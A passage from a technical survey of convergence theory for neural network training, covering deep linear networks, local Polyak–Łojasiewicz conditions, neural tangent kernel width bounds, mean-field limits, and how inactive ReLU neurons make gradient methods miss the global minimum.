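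They compared balanced starts with independent Gaussian weights in a regression task with 2,565 examples and 128 input features. With three layers, Gaussian starts converged within a few hundred steps for a range of standard deviations, and orders of magnitude more slowly outside it. With eight layers, this range was very narrow, and runs outside it often failed to converge within a million steps. Balanced starts converged quickly at both depths for almost every standard deviation they tried.

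For two layers, *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) also establishes a linear rate. The result holds when the "support gap", a property of the covariance of the starting weights, is positive, and the guaranteed rate is proportional to the gap. With small enough steps, gradient descent converges at a rate arbitrarily close to that of gradient flow.

### The zero-asymmetric start

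The margin condition still requires the network to start close enough to the target. Wu and colleagues removed this requirement with the zero-asymmetric (ZAS) initialisation, which sets the last layer to zero and every other layer to the identity matrix. The network starts as the zero function but, unlike a network with all weights at zero, it can train because its last layer receives a gradient at the first step.

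With two weights, this start is (a, b) = (1, 0). The flow keeps a² − b² = 1, so a is always at least 1 and the gradient for b is always at least as large as the error in magnitude. The starting product is zero, which favours neither sign, and the flow ends near (1.27, 0.79) if the target is 1 and near (1.27, −0.79) if it is −1.

For matrices, the conservation laws do the same work. They keep all singular values of the product of the lower layers at 1 or above, so the gradient for the last layer cannot vanish before the error does. For whitened data, Wu and colleagues proved that the loss under gradient flow is at most e^(−2t) times its starting value, for every target matrix and every depth. Every layer must be at least as wide as the input. Gradient descent needs step sizes of order 1/L³ for L layers, and reaches a loss of ε in a number of steps of order

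L³ log(1/ε).

This is polynomial in the depth L, whereas Shamir's lower bound for standard initialisations is exponential. In the experiments, the number of steps grew even more slowly, roughly in proportion to L for random targets and to √L for the negative identity.

### Random starts near zero

ZAS is a single, carefully chosen starting point. In *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, Elkabetz and Cohen (2021) proved a result for random balanced starts near zero, in networks with one output and whitened inputs. Gradient descent with small enough steps comes within any chosen distance of the global minimum with probability one, whereas the theorem of Arora and colleagues gave only a constant probability.

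The only bad direction for the starting product is exactly opposite to the target. With two or more inputs, a random vector almost never points that way. With a single input there are only two directions, so half of all balanced starts have the wrong sign and approach the saddle, as (1, −1) does. The theorem therefore requires at least two inputs.

Elkabetz and Cohen first proved convergence for gradient flow and then bounded the distance between the flow and gradient descent. That distance depends on how strongly the loss curves downward along the path, since downward curvature drives neighbouring paths apart. In deep linear networks this curvature can be arbitrarily strong, but it stays moderate along flows that start near zero.

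This guarantee is again far from practical. The number of steps grows exponentially with depth, and Elkabetz and Cohen leave open whether this can be avoided in their setting. For three layers and a target error of 0.01, their condition allows step sizes of at most about 5 × 10⁻²⁴. Their experiments suggest that this limit is a weakness of the proof. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, gradient descent took almost the same path with a step size of 0.001 as with steps up to 20 times smaller.

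### Stochastic gradient descent

Under stochastic gradient descent, the loss on the whole training set can rise from one step to the next, so the argument that the outputs stay bounded no longer applies. Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, dealt with this in October 2026 by adding a penalty on large weights,

λ(½‖θ‖²)^β,

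where β is at least the number of layers. When β equals that number, λ must also be large enough.

With suitably decreasing step sizes, they proved that the weights stay bounded with probability one, the penalised loss converges, and the distance from the weights to the set of critical points goes to zero. This is weaker than the flow theorem because the weights may keep drifting along the set without settling at one point. Their result also does not rule out the weights approaching saddle points.

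The critical points here are those of the penalised loss, and the penalty moves the minimum. In the two-weight network with λ = 0.01 and β = 3, the penalised loss is lowest at ab ≈ 0.97, where the original loss is about 0.0004 instead of zero.

For the plain squared loss, no one has yet proved that the weights of a deep linear network stay bounded under stochastic gradient descent. Nguegnang and colleagues found this very challenging to prove without the penalty and describe the problem as still open. In experiments with networks of three and four layers, the weights stayed bounded even with step sizes that the theorem does not allow.

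## Which conditions at the starting point guarantee a zero-loss solution nearby?

The proofs for linear networks used conservation laws to follow the weights all the way to a minimum. Most proofs for networks with activation functions instead show that the loss is steep enough around the starting point for gradient flow to bring it to zero before the weights have moved far.

### A steep slope and a short path

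Take a start θ₀ and the ball of radius r around it. Suppose that for some α > 0

|∇L(θ)|² ≥ αL(θ) everywhere in the ball, and 4L(θ₀) < r²α.

Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, proves that gradient flow from θ₀ then stays in the ball and converges to a zero-loss solution inside it. The argument takes only a few lines. As long as the flow is in the ball, dL/dt = −|∇L|² ≤ −αL, and therefore

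L(θ(t)) ≤ e^(−αt) L(θ₀).

The same inequality limits how far the weights travel. The square root of the loss falls at the rate |∇L|²/(2√L). Since |∇L| ≥ √(αL), this rate is at least (√α/2)·|∇L|, and |∇L| is the speed of the weights. Each unit of distance thus lowers √L by at least √α/2. Because √L cannot drop below zero, the whole path has length at most

2√(L(θ₀)/α) < r.

The flow never reaches the boundary of the ball, so both bounds hold for all time. The path has finite length, so it converges to a point, and the loss there is zero. The existence of a zero-loss solution is a conclusion of the theorem, not an assumption.

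Chatterjee proves the same for gradient descent with small enough steps, each of which lowers the loss by at least a fixed fraction. The largest step the proof allows gets smaller as the number of weights grows.

When the inequality |∇L|² ≥ αL holds for all weights, it is called the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which Boris Polyak used in the 1960s. *Local Conditions for Global Convergence of Gradient Flows and Proximal Point Sequences* (2023) credits the version around a starting point to Chatterjee, whose result first circulated in 2022, and to Oymak and Soltanolkotabi. *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent under a local Lojasiewicz condition* (2023) extends this local version to stochastic gradient descent, and *Understanding the training of infinitely deep and wide ResNets* (2024) extends it to residual networks in the limit of infinite depth and width.

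The one-weight example from the first section satisfies the condition when it starts at θ₀ = 0.1 with r = 0.2. Its ratio |∇L|²/L is 2(1 − θ²)²/(1 + θ²)⁴, which is smallest within the ball at θ = 0.3, giving α = 1.17. Then r²α = 0.047, which exceeds 4L(θ₀) = 0.020.

The start θ = 10 has the same loss, but no ball around it satisfies the condition. Any ball that reaches the solution at 0 also contains θ = 1, where the gradient vanishes although the loss is 1/8. The condition therefore distinguishes two starts that a threshold ε on the initial loss would treat the same. But it is far from necessary, because it covers only starts up to about 0.16, while the flow reaches zero loss from every positive start below 1.

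### From the weights to the predictions

To apply the condition to a network, one needs a lower bound on |∇L|²/L. For the squared loss, this bound comes from the way the predictions change. Let f_i be the network's output on training input x_i, ∇f_i the gradient of that output with respect to the weights, and z_i = y_i − f_i the error. Gradient flow moves the weights according to

θ' = (1/N) Σ z_j ∇f_j.

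Prediction i changes at the rate ∇f_i · θ', so the vector z of all N errors obeys

z' = −(1/N) H z, where H_ij = ∇f_i · ∇f_j.

The matrix H is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. It is a Gram matrix (a table of inner products) whose entry H_ij measures how much a step that corrects example j also changes the prediction for example i. In the first section's comparison model, where every error shrinks by the factor e^(−t/N), H is the identity matrix.

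The squared length of the gradient is zᵀHz/N² and the loss is |z|²/(2N), which gives

|∇L|²/L ≥ (2/N) · λ_min(H),

where λ_min is the least eigenvalue. A lower bound on λ_min(H) throughout a ball therefore supplies the constant α. The least eigenvalue is positive only if the N gradients ∇f_i are linearly independent, which takes at least N weights. Networks with fewer weights than data cannot meet the condition in this way.

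### Why great width keeps the kernel steady

A network with one hidden layer shows why width helps. Suppose that

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_k σ(w_k · x),

where the sum runs over m neurons, the entries of each w_k start as independent standard normal numbers, and the output weights a_k are fixed at 1 or −1. Only the w_k train. The kernel is then

H_ij = (x_i · x_j) · (1/m) Σ σ'(w_k · x_i) σ'(w_k · x_j).

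This matrix is an average over m independent neurons, so at initialisation it is close to its expected value when m is large. Under mild conditions on the inputs (typically that no two are parallel), the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of the expected matrix is positive.

The remaining question is whether H stays close to this matrix during training. As long as λ_min(H) is at least λ₀/2, the constant α is at least λ₀/N, and the path has length at most 2√(N·L(θ₀)/λ₀). This bound does not grow with the width m, because the factor 1/√m keeps the initial loss from growing with m. The path length measures the combined movement of all m neurons, so if it is 10 and there are a million neurons, the root-mean-square movement per neuron is at most 0.01.

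For a smooth activation function, such a small movement hardly changes the slopes σ'(w_k · x_i), so it hardly changes H. With enough neurons, the total change in H over the longest possible path is too small to push λ_min(H) below λ₀/2. The bound on the path therefore holds throughout training, and the loss converges to zero exponentially.

ReLU requires more work because its slope jumps between 0 and 1 when w_k · x_i changes sign, so proofs must show that this happens for only a small fraction of the neurons.

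### The theorems of 2018

Three groups extended this argument to deep networks in late 2018. Below, N is the number of training examples, D the depth and m the width of each layer.

Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, considered the squared loss and smooth activation functions such as softplus, with a fixed output layer. They assumed inputs of length 1, bounded labels and a positive least eigenvalue λ₀ for the kernel of the infinitely wide network. Gradient descent from random weights then converges to zero loss with high probability if m is at least of order

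N⁴ · 2^(O(D)) / λ₀⁴,

together with two further conditions on the width that also involve the failure probability. Each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2. For networks with residual connections, the exponential dependence on depth disappears, and a width of order N⁴D² suffices when factors that depend only on the data are left out.

In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) studied ReLU networks initialised with He's rule, assuming that any two inputs are at least a distance δ apart. They proved that gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent reach any target loss when the width m is polynomial in N, D and 1/δ. The core of their proof is again a bound of the form |∇L|² ≥ αL near the random start, where α grows in proportion to m. They did not try to make the polynomial small, and Du and colleagues put it at N³⁰D³⁰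 for an early version.

Du and colleagues concluded that residual connections exponentially improve the dependence on depth. Allen-Zhu and colleagues objected that, by their own theorem, fully connected networks also train in time polynomial in depth, so Du and colleagues' exponential upper bound for those networks does not prove that residual connections have this advantage. Du and colleagues replied that their result requires far less width than Allen-Zhu and colleagues' does when the number of examples is large.

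Zou, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, studied classification into two classes. They require inputs to be at least a distance φ apart only when their labels differ. With a width of order N²⁶D³⁸/φ⁸, up to logarithmic factors, gradient descent classifies every training example correctly. For losses such as cross-entropy, however, the width needed to push the loss below ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, so the theorem gives a wide enough network for each ε but does not show that the loss of any single network goes to zero. No zero-loss solution exists here, because cross-entropy is positive at all finite weights.

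### Smaller widths

Later work reduced these requirements by many orders of magnitude. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) did so with a better lower bound on the gradient and a better estimate of the path length, the two quantities the local condition depends on. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019) showed that for one hidden layer and a differentiable activation function, it is enough for the number of weights to exceed N² by a factor that depends on the inputs. *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) lowered this to about N^(3/2) weights for smooth activation functions. For ReLU networks, *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (2022) requires a width of about N³.

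Other proofs do not need every layer to be wide. *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* (2020) shows that a single wide layer is enough if the layers after it do not widen again. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) gives a proof for deep ReLU networks in which only the last hidden layer has to be very wide, with slightly more than N³ neurons.

In *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022) proved that, for deep networks with smooth activation functions and standard random weights, λ_min(H) is well above zero once there are slightly more than N weights between the last two hidden layers. This is close to the smallest possible size, and those layers need only about √N neurons each. Their guarantee for gradient descent, however, requires a specially chosen initialisation.

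The table shows the formulas' values for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with constants, logarithms, depth and data-dependent factors all set to 1.

| Result | Network | Required size | At N = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues, as Du and colleagues state it | deep, ReLU | N³⁰ neurons per layer | 10¹⁴¹ |
| Zou and colleagues | deep, ReLU, classification | N²⁶ neurons per layer | 10¹²² |
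| Du and colleagues | deep residual, smooth | N⁴ neurons per layer | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* | ReLU | N³ neurons | 10¹⁴ |
| *Towards moderate overparameterization* | one hidden layer, smooth | N² weights | 2.5 × 10⁹ |
| *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* | one hidden layer, smooth | N^(3/2) weights | 10⁷ |
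| Bombari and colleagues | deep, smooth, special start | N weights | 5 × 10⁴ |

The smallest network with which Zhang and colleagues nearly fitted random labels had 1.2 million weights, so the last two rows of the table are of a realistic order of magnitude, but the omitted factors matter. The condition of Bombari and colleagues contains log⁸N, which is about 1.9 × 10⁸ for N = 50,000. With a constant of 1, it requires two layers of about 3 million neurons each instead of 224. Adding examples can also shrink the eigenvalue λ₀, which enters the bound of Du and colleagues as 1/λ₀⁴, and never increases it.

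Classification with the logistic loss needs less width. According to *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (2019), a width that grows only like a power of log N is enough for two-layer ReLU networks when the training data are well separated. The paper works towards the same result for deep networks. Like the results of Zou and colleagues, these theorems guarantee a small loss but not convergence to a point where the loss is zero.

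### Do such networks learn features?

The main objection to these theorems is that they succeed by keeping the network almost unchanged. If the weights barely move, the output is close to its linear approximation around the start:

f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + ∇f_θ₀(x) · (θ − θ₀).

Training then amounts to linear regression on the features ∇f_θ₀(x), which are fixed by the random initialisation. The hidden layers do not learn features from the data, although researchers usually credit feature learning with much of the success of deep networks. Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, say that convergence in this "lazy" regime comes "at the cost of being essentially a linear model".

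Allen-Zhu and colleagues answered that when a network has very many weights, a tiny change to each can still alter the outputs completely. They conceded that practical training often moves the weights further than their theorem allows. But when they examined the loss of a 32-layer residual network at several stages of training on CIFAR-10, the gradient remained large and negative curvature was insignificant in comparison. This suggests that the inequality behind the proofs may hold well outside the region where anyone has proved it, at least for image classification.

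Laziness comes from the factor 1/√m in the output and the matching learning rate, not from width alone. Under other scalings, such as μP, the features of an infinitely wide network still change noticeably during training.

Proofs that allow the weights to move freely tend to reach weaker conclusions. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) requires only one wide block near the output, with more than N·d neurons for inputs of dimension d, and its learning rate need not shrink with the width. It proves that gradient descent comes close to a critical point. All critical points outside an exceptional set are global minimisers, but the proof does not rule out ending near a point in that set.

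*Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (2026) gives a convergence rate without conditions on the start, the data, the depth or the width. It also guarantees convergence only to a critical point. A stronger guarantee would need conditions on the start, because in the two-weight linear network, gradient descent from (1, −1) converges to a saddle.

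### Wide networks whose neurons move

Another scaling divides the output by m instead of √m:

f(x) = (1/m) Σ a_k σ(w_k · x),

with a correspondingly larger learning rate. Each neuron then moves by an amount that does not shrink as m grows, so the features do change. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, theorists describe the network by the distribution μ of its neurons (a, w), the mean-field limit. The output is linear in μ, so the squared loss is convex in μ even though it is not convex in the weights.

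*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* proved in May 2026 that if the distribution of neurons converges during training, its limit is a global minimiser. The starting distribution must have full support, meaning that every region of (a, w) space contains some neurons, as with Gaussian weights. The theorem does not require a low initial loss.

The proof uses escape to infinity to reach a contradiction:

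1. Suppose the distribution converges to some μ that is not a minimiser. Let g(w) be the average over the training data of the error f(x_j) − y_j times σ(w · x_j). It measures how the loss would respond to a little more weight on a neuron with inner weights w. If g were zero for every w, convexity would make μ a minimiser, so g is not zero everywhere.
2. A neuron's output weight changes at the rate a' = −g(w), and so a²/2 grows at the rate −a·g(w). The proof constructs an "escape region" of neurons for which −a·g(w) stays above some η > 0 from then on.
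3. Because of the full support, a positive fraction p of all neurons lies in this region. The average of a² over all neurons is therefore at least 2ηp·t after a further time t, and it grows without bound.
4. Convergence here refers to the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures the mean squared distance that neurons must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the distribution converges in this sense, the average of a² stays bounded, which contradicts the previous step.

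The assumption of convergence is therefore strong, because it excludes every run in which the weights diverge to infinity.

Constructing the escape region also requires technical conditions on g, which depend on the activation function. The theorem covers tanh, sigmoid, GELU and SiLU, and a single attention layer with many heads. For GELU and SiLU, one construction assumes that the inputs have a continuous distribution, so it does not apply directly to a finite training set. Another works for finite data if |g|² has a non-degenerate local maximum.

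The theorem has a corollary for networks of finite width. Under the same assumptions, for every ε > 0 there is a width beyond which gradient flow ends with a loss within ε of the infimum. The corollary does not give this width or guarantee that a network of any particular width reaches its minimum.

An experiment in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) suggests that a moderate width can be enough to reach the global optimum in simple cases. A student network was trained on a stream of fresh examples to match a small teacher network with two inputs. A student with 5 neurons, more than the teacher had, could still miss the global optimum, while students with 20, 100 and 1,000 neurons reached it.

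### A positive start at fixed width

Chatterjee's main application keeps the width and depth fixed and chooses the starting weights so that the local condition holds. The two-weight linear network shows the idea. With first-layer weight b, output weight a and loss ½(ab − 1)², the ratio |∇L|²/L equals 2(a² + b²). Start at (A, 0), so that the first layer is zero. The loss there is ½ whatever A is. In the ball of radius A/2, the weights stay at least A/2 away from the origin, which gives α = A²/2. The condition 4L(θ₀) < r²α becomes

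2 < A⁴/8,

and it holds for every A above 2. From (3, 0), for example, the flow ends near (3.02, 0.33). A large output weight makes the gradient for the first layer large, so that a small change in that layer is enough to fit the data. This is again lazy training, which here results from the scale of the output weight instead of the width.

The zero-asymmetric start (1, 0) of Wu and colleagues fails the condition, although the conservation law proves convergence from there. The local condition depends only on the worst point in the ball, which may be far from the actual path.

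Chatterjee's theorem extends the idea to a feedforward network of any fixed depth and width with the squared loss. The activation functions must be twice continuously differentiable, strictly increasing and zero at zero, as tanh is. The inputs x₁, …, x_N must be linearly independent. The start has

- zero weights in the first layer and zero biases,
- strictly positive weights in all the layers between the first and the last,
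- output weights that all exceed some threshold A₀.

Gradient flow from such a start converges to a zero-loss solution, and so does gradient descent with small enough steps.

The proof bounds λ_min(H) from below using only the first-layer gradients. The derivative of the output f(x) with respect to the weight from input coordinate s to neuron k is x_s·q_k(x), where q_k(x) combines the weights and activation slopes of all the later layers. Because the later weights are positive and the activation functions are increasing, all contributions to q_k are positive and cannot cancel. So q_k stays away from zero in a ball around the start and grows in proportion to the output weights. Since the inputs are linearly independent, the N gradients are too. The network starts as the zero function, so the initial loss is half the mean square of the labels, regardless of the size of the output weights. Large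 enough output weights therefore always satisfy the condition.

The threshold A₀ has an explicit formula, which Chatterjee did not try to optimise. For example, the formula requires output weights of about 590 when the inputs are the ten coordinate vectors in ten dimensions, the labels have mean square 1, and the network has two hidden layers of five neurons with smooth leaky-ReLU activations and hidden weights of 0.5.

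### Random starts and small experiments

Chatterjee also shows that gradient descent from random Gaussian weights converges to a zero-loss solution with positive probability, under the additional assumption that the slopes of the activation functions lie between two positive constants. The proof relies on the event that the first layer's weights are small and all weights in the later layers fall between 2M and 3M for some large M.

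Chatterjee points out that this event is extremely rare, with a probability bound that is exponentially small in the number of weights after the first layer. A network with two hidden layers of five neurons and one output has 30 such weights. The probability that they are all positive is already 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, and with ten neurons per layer it is about 10⁻³³. The result shows that repeated attempts would eventually succeed, but it does not explain why ordinary training usually works the first time.

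Chatterjee compared four initialisations of networks with two hidden layers, using small synthetic datasets and 4,000 steps of gradient descent. The positive initialisation set hidden weights to 0.5 and output weights to 1. At a width of five neurons, its loss fell exponentially over several orders of magnitude, while the standard Gaussian initialisation did not consistently reach zero loss. Gaussian initialisations did better at a width of ten but could still train more slowly than the positive one. Larger output weights made training faster.

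Output weights of 1 are far below what the formula for A₀ requires in the example above, so the experiments probably test the recipe outside the range the proof covers. Training is faster with larger output weights because they act much like a larger learning rate. In the two-weight network, α grows with the square of the output weight. All four starts used the same step size of 0.001, so some of the difference in speed may disappear if the step size is tuned for each start.

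In these experiments, all neurons in a hidden layer start with identical positive weights and therefore stay identical, so a network of any width behaves like one with a single neuron in each hidden layer. The theorem allows unequal positive weights, but the experiments show that even this degenerate network can fit the data.

### What linearly independent inputs allow

One neuron per layer can be enough because the assumption on the data is so strong. If the inputs x₁, …, x_N are linearly independent, the N equations

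u · x_i = y_i

have a solution u for any labels. A linear model without any hidden layer therefore fits the data exactly, and its loss is convex, so gradient descent with small enough steps finds such a fit from every start. Chatterjee notes the corresponding fact for a network with a single hidden neuron. What the theorem adds is that depth and nonlinear activation functions need not get in the way: a network of any shape can start so that it solves a problem that linear regression also solves.

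The training inputs can be linearly independent only if there are at least as many input dimensions as training examples. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so at most 3,072 of the 50,000 training images can be independent. The points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0) from the first section, which no straight line fits, also violate the assumption. Chatterjee does not claim a guarantee for data with many more examples than dimensions, but suggests that the assumption may be natural after the inputs are mapped to a higher-dimensional space.

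Dana and colleagues keep the high-dimensional inputs but drop the special construction. They study gradient flow on ReLU networks with one hidden layer and nearly orthogonal inputs. Random inputs are nearly orthogonal when the dimension is at least of order N². About log N neurons are then enough for the loss to converge to zero with high probability, starting from random weights of any overall scale. For 1,000 examples and a failure probability of 1%, their theorem requires 47 neurons.

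Dana and colleagues require each neuron's output weight a_k to start at least as large in magnitude as the length of its input weight vector w_k. As in linear networks, a_k² − |w_k|² stays constant along the gradient flow, so the output weight can never change sign. The proof then shows that if a neuron with the right output sign responds to an example at the start, some such neuron responds to it at all later times, so the example keeps contributing to the gradient. Dana and colleagues note that PyTorch's default initialisation is very unlikely to satisfy the condition, and they give a case in which training from a start that violates it fails to fit the data.

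The objection about lazy training doesn't apply to this result, since the weights may move far, but the objection about linear models does, because nearly orthogonal inputs are linearly independent. Dana and colleagues would like to extend the proof from about √d examples in d dimensions to about d, but even at that size linear regression would fit the data exactly.

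## How does training from a random starting point miss the global minimum?

The guarantees in the previous section require a very wide network, specially chosen starting weights or data that a linear model could fit. When none of these conditions holds, training from random weights can end with a loss above the infimum. The best-understood cause is a property of ReLU.

### Inactive neurons

If w·x + b is negative for every input that can occur, a ReLU neuron always outputs zero and is called inactive or dead. The gradients for w and b contain the slope of ReLU, which is zero at all these inputs. The gradient for the output weight contains the neuron's output, which is also zero. None of the neuron's weights change, so it stays inactive whatever the learning rate.

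Random biases often produce inactive neurons. With a single input between −1 and 1, a neuron is inactive when b < −|w|. If w and b are standard normal, this happens with probability ¼. A layer of 20 neurons then starts with an average of five inactive ones, and the chance that it has none is 0.3%.

A neuron with more inputs is less likely to be inactive across its whole input range. With ten inputs between −1 and 1, this requires b < −(|w_1| + … + |w_10|), which has a probability of at most 1.4 in 100,000. With the usual zero biases it cannot happen, because w·x is positive at one corner of the cube of possible inputs.

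### Local minima at many levels

A network with 20 hidden neurons, five of them inactive, computes a function that a network with 15 could also compute. *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Jentzen and Riekert, 2024) uses this to construct spurious local minima, meaning those with a loss above the infimum. The construction starts with the best network with k hidden neurons and adds inactive neurons until the width is m. Small changes to the weights do not activate the added neurons, and the other k neurons are already optimal, so the result is a local minimum of the larger network.

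For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, a continuous target function and inputs spread over a cube, each additional neuron provably lowers the best possible loss until it reaches zero. Each number of neurons k from 0 to m therefore gives a local minimum with a different loss.

For example, let the target be x², with x uniform between −1 and 1. A ReLU network with m neurons is piecewise linear with at most m + 1 pieces. For even m, its lowest mean squared error is

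4 / (45(m + 1)⁴).

The lowest loss is 0.089 without any neurons (the best constant prediction), 0.0011 with two and 0.00014 with four. A network with 100 neurons has local minima at all three of these loss values, although its infimum is 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Jentzen and Riekert also proved that, at any depth, no critical point has a higher loss than the best constant prediction. The squared loss is convex in the weights of the output layer, so at a critical point these weights are optimal for the given hidden neurons. They must therefore do at least as well as setting them all to zero and using only the constant term. In the example, this means a run that converges to finite weights cannot end with a loss above 0.089.

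### Why SGD and Adam miss the minimum

Local minima matter only if training ends at them. Jentzen and Riekert proved that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) almost always misses the global minimum of wide networks under these conditions:

- **Network.** It has one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, one output and the squared loss, averaged over the whole data distribution.
- **Data.** The inputs have a continuous density that is positive throughout the interior of a cube. The average label is a continuous function of the input, and no network of width m reproduces this function exactly.
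- **Start.** The hidden layer's weights and biases are independent draws from one distribution with positive density around zero. Its scale may depend on m.

Let q be the probability that a neuron starts inactive on the whole cube. The probability that the loss comes arbitrarily close to its infimum is then at most

e^(−qm).

The bound holds for any learning rates and batch sizes, and also for SGD with momentum, AdaGrad, RMSprop and Adam.

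The proof has three steps:

1. An inactive neuron never receives a gradient. All these methods leave a weight alone if its gradient has always been zero, so the neuron stays inactive.
2. With one inactive neuron, the network can do no better than the best network of width m − 1. That loss is strictly above the infimum for width m.
3. The neurons start independently, so the chance that none is inactive is (1 − q)^m, which is at most e^(−qm).

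For the target x² with standard normal weights and biases, q is ¼. The probability of success is at most 0.7% with 20 neurons and at most about 10⁻¹¹ with 100.

The loss after such a failure can be tiny. With 100 neurons, about 25 start inactive, and the other 75 can at best reach an error of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹. That is three times the infimum, but about 30 million times smaller than the error of the best constant function. Jentzen and Riekert stress that their theorem does not show that training fails in the practical sense, since the final loss may still approach the infimum as the width grows.

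The bound is also weak for networks with many inputs. With the ten inputs above, qm reaches 1 only above 70,000 neurons. With zero biases on a cube centred on the origin, q is zero and the bound is 1, so it rules nothing out.

*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2025) extends the result to deep ReLU networks and to the loss on a finite training set. It assumes that all inputs are distinct, that the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, up to scale, and that the first-layer biases are not vanishingly small compared with the weights. Most importantly, it assumes that the probability of the training loss having a positive infimum tends to one as the networks grow. Under these assumptions, the probability that the loss reaches or approaches this infimum at any point in training falls to zero at least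 exponentially in the width of the first hidden layer or in the depth.

Wide networks again fail because of inactive neurons. If the first hidden layer has three or more, training cannot reach the infimum of the loss. For deep networks, the proof uses the case where all of a layer's weights and biases start negative. Because the layer's inputs come from ReLU neurons, they are never negative, so the whole layer outputs zero and the network remains a constant function during training. In a network with 50 hidden layers of two neurons each, the probability of this is at least 54%. With ten neurons per layer, the probability for a given layer is about 10⁻³³, so depth alone causes this failure only in extremely narrow networks.

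The theorem covers nine common optimisers but not AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay that is standard for language models. AdamW shrinks weights even when their gradient is zero. But if it shrinks w and b by the same factor, w·x + b keeps its sign and an inactive neuron stays inactive, so the same obstacle probably remains.

### A guarantee for one neuron

*Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) gives a condition on the starting loss that rules out this kind of failure for a single ReLU neuron. The neuron has weights w, a bias b and no output weight, and it learns a target neuron of the same form. The loss F is half the mean squared error over the input distribution.

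When the inputs fill a ball with a density bounded away from zero, every critical point other than the target and the origin is an inactive neuron, with the same loss as the zero vector, F(0). If the starting loss is below F(0) and never rises, the weights cannot reach any of these points.

They prove that gradient descent with small enough steps converges to the target from every start with F(w₀) < F(0), assuming the inputs are bounded and not concentrated in thin slabs. The squared distance to the target shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. When the loss is below F(0), the two neurons must both be active on at least a minimum share of the inputs, and on those inputs the gradient pulls the weights towards the target.

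Suppose the target is max(0, x), with x uniform between −1 and 1. Then F(0) is 0.083. With b = 0, a start at w = 0.1 meets the condition because its loss is 0.068, while a start at w = −0.1 narrowly fails it with a loss of 0.084. The condition is not necessary for convergence. A start at w = 3, b = 0 has loss 0.33, but gradient flow soon takes the loss below 0.083, and the weights then converge to those of the target.

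The constants are again far from practical. For the start w = 0.1, the theorem allows step sizes up to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and guarantees that the squared distance halves within about 7 × 10²⁰ steps.

Random starts usually qualify if the bias starts at zero and the weight vector is short, with a uniformly random direction. The loss is

F(w) = F(0) + ½E[σ(w·x)²] − E[σ(w·x)σ(v·x)],

where v is the target and both vectors include the bias. For short w, the last term outweighs the one before it, provided that the two neurons overlap enough. Vardi and colleagues showed that an angle of at most 135 degrees between the two weight vectors is sufficient, if the target's bias is not too negative. A random direction misses this range with probability ¼ for two inputs and 0.75% for ten. The probability of a qualifying start is therefore at least 1 − e^(−Ω(d)), meaning that the chance of a miss falls exponentially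 with the number of inputs d.

They also gave two cases in which failure is common:

- **Random bias.** Suppose that the weights and the bias all start uniformly between −1 and 1, and the inputs fill a ball of radius r. Gradient descent then never leaves its starting point with probability above ½ − r√d. For 100 inputs and r = 0.01, this is 40%.
- **Target with a very negative bias.** The target neuron is active only on a thin cap at the edge of the ball. Even with a zero starting bias, gradient flow misses the target with a probability close to ½.

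In the second case, the remaining loss is exponentially small in d if the inputs are uniform, because hardly any inputs lie in the cap. The loss can be large if half the inputs lie in the cap. Without a bias, gradient flow on uniform inputs in a ball reaches the target with probability one.

### The same procedure, two outcomes

The rule about the zero vector does not carry over to networks with trainable output weights. *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN* (2018) studies a small convolutional network,

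f = Σ a_j σ(w · z_j),

which applies one filter w to several separate patches z_j of the input. The target has the same form, and the inputs are normally distributed. Gradient descent from random weights, with the length of the filter normalised, reaches the target with constant probability. With constant probability, it instead converges to a spurious local minimum.

Two patches and target output weights (1, −1) are enough to see why. Let φ be the angle between the filter and the target filter, and let s measure how far the output weights point in the direction (1, −1). Two effects reinforce each other:

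- If φ is below 90 degrees, the gradient pulls s towards a positive value, and if φ is above 90 degrees, towards a negative one.
- If s is positive, φ shrinks, and if s is negative, φ grows.

A start with φ < 90° and s > 0 therefore leads to the target. A start with φ > 90° and s < 0 leads to the opposite filter, with s ≈ −0.47. Each combination has probability ¼ under a symmetric random start. In the remaining half of cases, the outcome depends on whether φ crosses 90° or s crosses 0 first.

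The loss, half the mean squared error, is 0.27 at the spurious minimum and 0.34 for a network that always outputs zero. So a start close to the spurious minimum has a lower loss than the zero network, but training from there still misses the global minimum.

### Polynomial networks of even degree

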